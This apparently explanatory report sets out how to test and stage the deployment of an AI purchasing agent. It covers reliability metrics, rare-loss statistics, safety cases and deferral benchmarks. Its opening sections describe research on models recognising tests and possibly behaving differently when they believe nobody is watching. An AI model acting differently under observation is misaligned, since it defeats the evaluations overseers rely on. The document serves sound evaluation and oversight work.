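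A model can also distinguish tests from real use without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six models that anyone can download. In every model, part of this activity distinguished test questions from real ones better than chance. Yet on 1,000 questions from an honesty test, the models showed signs of awareness in at most 6.1% of their answers, and the internal signal was a poor predictor of which answers those were. Counting answers that show awareness is therefore a poor way to identify which results it has affected.

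Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Abdelnabi and Salem adjusted models' internal signals that they were being tested. This changed safety-related behavior, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, adding or removing remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning had little or no effect on its answers. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), other researchers found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. A high recognition score is therefore a reason to check whether a model behaves differently in tests, but it doesn't show that the model does.

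Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was aligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Most research on whether models recognize tests uses chat, coding and safety tests, so it gives little idea of how often an agent recognizes a simulated shop or whether doing so would change the prices it sets.

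### Would more realistic tests solve this?

More realistic tests remove some of the clues that a scenario is a test, such as suppliers with implausible names or a company with no history. But realistic tasks aren't enough by themselves. The study by Li and colleagues included GDPval, a benchmark of realistic professional work. GPT-5.4 often judged these records by the underlying task, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often treated explicit signs of testing as decisive. Instructions that mention a score could similarly reveal that a realistic purchasing task is a test.

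Building tests from real conversations doesn't remove every trace either. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations, but the judges' ratings still depended on which model had written the original.

Real use can also look like a test. Anthropic's shop agents received requests for tungsten cubes and a contract for onions, which a model could easily mistake for a tester's inventions. An agent that is careless whenever it suspects a simulation might therefore be careless with some real customers. Testers could check for this by sending the same request with and without obvious signs of a test and comparing the agent's decisions.

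A trial in the agent's actual job avoids much of the problem, because the customers and consequences are real whatever the agent believes. The result still depends on the trial's conditions. If a manager reads every message during the trial and none afterwards, the agent may behave differently once it can tell that nobody is reading.

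## What evidence justifies giving an agent a role

Whether an agent is fit for use depends on the job, the authority it is given, the safeguards around it and what would happen without it. Suppose the office manager of a small firm with three coffee shops places about 40 supply orders a week. An agent might be fit to reorder milk, with a limit of $500 an order, but unfit to sign the lease on a fourth shop, even though its test scores are the same in both cases.

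Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and evidence. The firm's owner also has to decide what to compare the agent with and when to take the job away again. A full claim for the purchasing agent could look like this:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Reorders goods already on the firm's list from 30 approved suppliers, and signs no contracts |
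| Comparison | Costs less than the manager's ordering, counting her time, and less than a simple reorder rule |
| Acceptable losses | At most $500 on one order and $6,000 in a week, with no lies to suppliers |
| Evidence | Simulation, then recommendations on real orders, then orders that the manager approved |
| Withdrawal | The manager takes over after any order outside the scope, or after a month without savings |

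An organization can withdraw an agent from a role only if someone can stop the agent and still knows how to do the job. If the manager leaves and nobody else learns her suppliers' habits, the firm will probably keep a bad agent longer than it should.

### How a safety case works

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power use a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case usually has claims, evidence and arguments, according to Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is facts that people can trust, such as test results. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

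A claim about an agent can be false even when all the evidence for it is true. Suppose the owner claims that the agent can't cost the firm more than $6,000 in a week. The evidence is that the agent's bank card has a weekly limit of $6,000, and that the bank declined all 50 test payments that would have exceeded it. The owner argues that the agent can spend money only through the card. But the agent also has an email account, and a supplier who accepts an order by email can send the firm an invoice for $20,000. The owner could fix this by getting suppliers to agree to accept the agent's orders only once it has paid for them by card.

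A *defeater* is a fact that could undo a claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a trial safety case for a coding agent, with defeaters recorded alongside the claims. The case supports a decision about funding more work, so its claim is only that the developers could argue the agent is safe to deploy once they have added the planned controls and collected the missing evidence. The coffee firm could also write a safety case, with a modest claim for each stage of testing.

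Lee and colleagues note that AI systems often have no fixed right answers to test against, so developers argue that a system is no worse than the present one. The weakness of this argument is that nobody formally certified the present system either. If the office manager overpays by 15%, an agent could do better than her and still waste money. This is one reason to include a reorder rule in the comparison.

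### Measuring reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Metrics | How the researchers measured them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Ran each task five times |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Compared success with and without each change |
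| Predictability | Calibration, ability to tell successes from failures, Brier score | Asked the agent for its confidence after each task |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation, severity of violations | Had a language model read the logs |

Fifteen models released between March 2024 and May 2026 were tested on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The other consisted of the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after an audit found errors in the other 24.

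If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

A success rate of 0.9 on a task gives a consistency score of 0.64, and a rate of 0.5 gives 0. Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time over 100 tasks. One always succeeds at the same 60 tasks and fails at the other 40, so its average consistency is 1. The other has a 60% chance at every task and scores 0.04. The owner could give the first agent the 60 tasks it can do and leave the rest to a person, but dividing the tasks wouldn't help with the second. Estimating the success rate from only five runs makes erratic agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance at every task would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because it sometimes succeeds or fails several times in a row by luck.

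Accuracy rose steadily over these two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rate. On GAIA, however, their confidence was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so it would be a poor guide to which answers a person should check.

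Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how the metrics work. If a model's success rate on a hard task rises from 20% to 50%, its accuracy improves but its consistency on that task falls from 0.36 to 0. Most models also scored near the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, which left little room for improvement. A model can therefore become more useful while its reliability score barely changes.

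High consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time, and suggest that users leave out dimensions that conflict with their goals. Varying actions can also be the better policy under uncertainty. An agent that never tries a different supplier can't find out whether another one is better, and if it always gives in on the third round of bargaining, suppliers learn to wait. Consistent agents can also be wrong, since an agent that fails a task in all five runs scores 1 for consistency, the same as one that succeeds every time.

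Because luck affects how orders turn out, the firm should give the agent the same case several times and compare its decisions, not their results. The firm can require near-perfect consistency where variation serves no purpose, such as in obeying the spending limit, and allow more variation elsewhere.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organizations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to real use, with higher minimums for agents that do more without human review. They say an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working on its own. They also warn that developers can optimize for the metrics, and that good scores are necessary but not sufficient.

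### Rare and large losses

Suppose the agent saves the firm $20 on each order, mostly in the manager's time, but with probability q an order costs the firm $60,000, perhaps because it commits the shops to years of deliveries they don't need. The average gain per order is

20 − 60,000q

which is zero when q is 1 in 3,000. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the agent would cost the firm an average of $40 per order. A trial of 300 orders would still have a 74% chance of showing no large loss and a saving of $6,000.

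To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 3,000, the firm needs enough loss-free orders that such a run would have at most a 5% chance at that rate:

(1 − 1/3,000)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives n = 8,986, or about 9,000 orders if each order is an independent episode. (Dividing 3 by the rate gives a quick approximation.) At 40 orders a week, the test would take more than four years. If one large loss occurs during that time, the required total rises to about 14,200 orders. Even an agent with half the break-even rate would have only a 22% chance of passing the test by completing 9,000 orders without a loss.

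The break-even rate also depends on the alternative. If a simple reorder rule would save $18 per order with no risk of a large loss, the agent adds only $2 per order. It then breaks even at one loss in 30,000 orders, and the firm would need about 90,000 orders without a loss.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent. Suppose the firm simulates 9,000 orders from its 30 suppliers, and whether the agent fails depends on how a supplier writes its catalogue. Repeating orders from the same catalogue then adds almost no information, and the test amounts to about 30 independent trials. Even if the agent never fails in the test, it could still be mishandling nearly one such catalogue in ten. A second agent that checks the orders may not help much if it uses the same model. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents built on the same model often fail together, so multiplying their separate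 error rates underestimates how often both fail.

Changing conditions also weaken the result. Over four years of orders, some suppliers will close, others will change how they sell, and fraudsters may learn which messages the agent accepts.

A spending cap can reduce the evidence needed far more than any improvement in testing. If no order can cost more than $500 and the average saving is still $20, the agent breaks even at one total loss in 25 orders, and 74 orders without a loss are enough. The firm also needs a weekly limit, because 120 bad orders at $500 each would total $60,000.

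Human approval helps if the reviewer catches mistakes. Suppose the manager would stop nine out of ten of the orders that lead to a $60,000 loss, and each review costs $5 of her time. The saving falls to $15 per order, so the firm can tolerate one uncaught loss in 4,000 orders. Since the manager catches 90% of the mistakes, the agent can make one in 400 orders. Showing that it meets that rate takes about 1,200 orders without a mistake. But the manager may become less attentive after approving hundreds of good orders. The owner could check by occasionally adding a fake bad order to the queue and cancelling it if the manager approves it.

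The firm can also concentrate its tests on the conditions where failures are most likely or most severe, as Pan and colleagues recommend. Suppose the agent can lose $60,000 only by mishandling an ambiguous quantity, such as "50" from a supplier who sells by the pallet, and that one order in 100 contains one. Its failure rate stays below break-even if it mishandles fewer than one in 30 of these orders. About 90 tests on such orders without a failure would show that. The weak point is the assumption that the agent can't lose the money in any other way.

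### When an agent should ask a person

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes that an agent defer when deferring has a better expected result than acting. In that study, a weaker model defers to a stronger one, but the same rule works for asking a person. Suppose a question costs $6 of the manager's time and always gets the right answer. If a wrong order costs $60 because the firm can return most of the goods, the agent should ask when its chance of being wrong is above 10%. If the firm can't return the goods and a mistake costs $600, it should ask when the chance is above 1%.

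The rule works only if the agent's estimate of its own error is accurate. An agent that estimates its chance of error at 0.5% when the true chance is 5% would place the $600 order without asking, saving $6 but losing $30 on average.

Even an agent that knows every relevant fact may need to ask before acting if nobody has given it permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) distinguishes four responses: acting, asking for permission, asking for missing information and refusing. It has 156 short scenarios, most of them in pairs that differ in one respect, such as whether the action moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently.

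If a test rewarded only caution, an agent could get a perfect score by refusing everything. *AgentAbstain* (2026) prevents this by pairing each task the agent should do with a version in which one change makes acting wrong. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always refuses or always acts scores zero.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, penalize unnecessary questions directly. They took programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary details in each. The agent discovers most of the gaps only as it works. Precision is the share of its questions that address a real gap, recall is the share of gaps it resolves, and the score is

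2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores only 14.5%. Given all the details, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to ask for missing details, it solved 39%. This was still the best result of the four models tested, all of which now have successors.

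This score weights every gap equally, although a misunderstanding about the color of cups costs far less than one about a pallet. The coffee firm could instead add up the cost of the manager's time for each question and the actual cost of each mistake. Using the costs in the earlier example, an agent that asked about all 40 orders would cost $240 a week, while one that never asked and made one irreversible mistake would cost $600.

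Pochampally's results show why a test should report unnecessary questions and missed questions separately. A policy of always asking for permission matched the majority of three human annotators in 47.7% of scenarios. A keyword rule, which Pochampally wrote after seeing the benchmark, matched the majority in 69.1%, a higher rate than eight of the ten models. But the rule gave different answers within only 9 of the 48 matched pairs, so it mostly missed the differences that should matter.

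The models also asked less often when they carried out a task than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments, but only 4.2% of its runs with tools ended in a question to the user. The two settings differed in several ways, and the instructions for the tool runs never mentioned permission, so the cause is unclear. When the right decision followed from a written rule, the three models tested were at least 97% accurate. The firm should therefore write down when the agent must ask, then count how often it asks when using real tools.

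### From simulation to limited authority

The firm can now test the purchasing agent in stages and decide beforehand what would stop it from moving on:

| Stage | What the agent does | What would stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Orders for simulated shops and handles about 90 deliberately difficult cases | It costs more than the reorder rule, or it exceeds a limit or pays a false supplier even once |
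| Shadow operation, eight weeks | Recommends real orders while the manager decides | It often lacks facts that the manager has, or its orders would have left a shop without milk |
| Approval, eight weeks | Places orders after the manager approves them | She has to block a costly order, or checking takes as long as ordering did |
| Limited authority | Places orders of up to $500 alone, within $6,000 a week, and asks about the rest | It orders outside its scope, deceives a supplier or stops saving money |

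The difficult cases should include a duplicate invoice, an ambiguous quantity and an email in which a supplier appears to announce new bank details. If the agent fails one, the developer can fix the fault, but the next test needs new cases of the same kind.

Shadow operation can reveal that some of the information the job requires isn't in the records. For example, the manager may know from a phone call that a street festival will double Saturday's trade. If she often overrides the agent for such reasons, the firm needs a way to give the agent this kind of information before going further.

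In the approval stage, a coin toss could decide which goods the agent orders and which the manager keeps ordering herself, so that the owner can compare the costs of the two groups. The agent would place about 160 orders in eight weeks, half of the total. If none of them, including those the manager blocked, contained a serious mistake, the true rate of serious mistakes would be below about 1.9% with 95% confidence. At that rate, with the $500 cap, these mistakes would cost at most about $9 per order on average, less than half of the $20 saving. For an agent that could lose $60,000 at a time, 160 orders would be far too few.

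Once the agent orders alone, the firm should record the number of orders as well as the number of mistakes. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with test records of self-driving cars in California from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Waymo's drove much further, so their rate was lower, at 0.083 per thousand miles compared with 0.593 for Zoox. Similarly, a purchasing agent that makes two mistakes in June and three in December may be doing better in December if it placed twice as many orders that month.

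The agent would save this firm about $800 a week, which could justify several months of testing. A single shop that places five orders a week would save $100 a week, so it would probably do better with the reorder rule, or with an agent whose seller can provide evidence from similar shops.

### What survives an update

Lee and colleagues point out that the company behind a model may change it without the control of the people who use it. Pan and colleagues recommend recording every change to the model, instructions, tools or workflow and retesting whatever it affects. Some of the purchasing agent's evidence would survive a new model:

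| Evidence | After a new model |
|---|---|
| The manager's costs and the reorder rule's results | Still valid while prices and demand stay similar |
| The bank's limits on the card | Still valid if the agent has no other way to commit money |
| The simulator and the difficult cases | Reusable, but the agent has to take the tests again |
| The manager's success at catching mistakes | Uncertain, because the new model's mistakes may be harder to spot |
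| The agent's error rate and how often it asks | No longer reliable |

A new harness can undermine a safety case even if the model stays the same and every old test result is correct. If the new harness adds a tool for accepting suppliers' quotes, the agent can commit the firm to a purchase without using the card, and the argument for the $6,000 limit fails. The owner should check the argument again before rerunning any tests.

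The firm can compare two models with little work by running both on the 320 saved cases from shadow operation, several times each. If their usual decisions differ in 25 cases, the manager needs to examine only those. This comparison would miss mistakes that both models make, and it can't show how suppliers would respond to the new agent's messages. The new agent should therefore return to the approval stage for a few weeks, and the firm should keep the old version available in case the new one does worse.

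If the provider replaces the model every six months, the agent will place about 1,040 orders with each version. A loss-free record of that length shows only that the rate of serious mistakes is below about 1 in 350. That is more than enough for orders capped at $500, but no version would reach the 9,000 orders needed for decisions that could lose $60,000. The firm would have to have a person make those decisions, or find a way to limit the loss.
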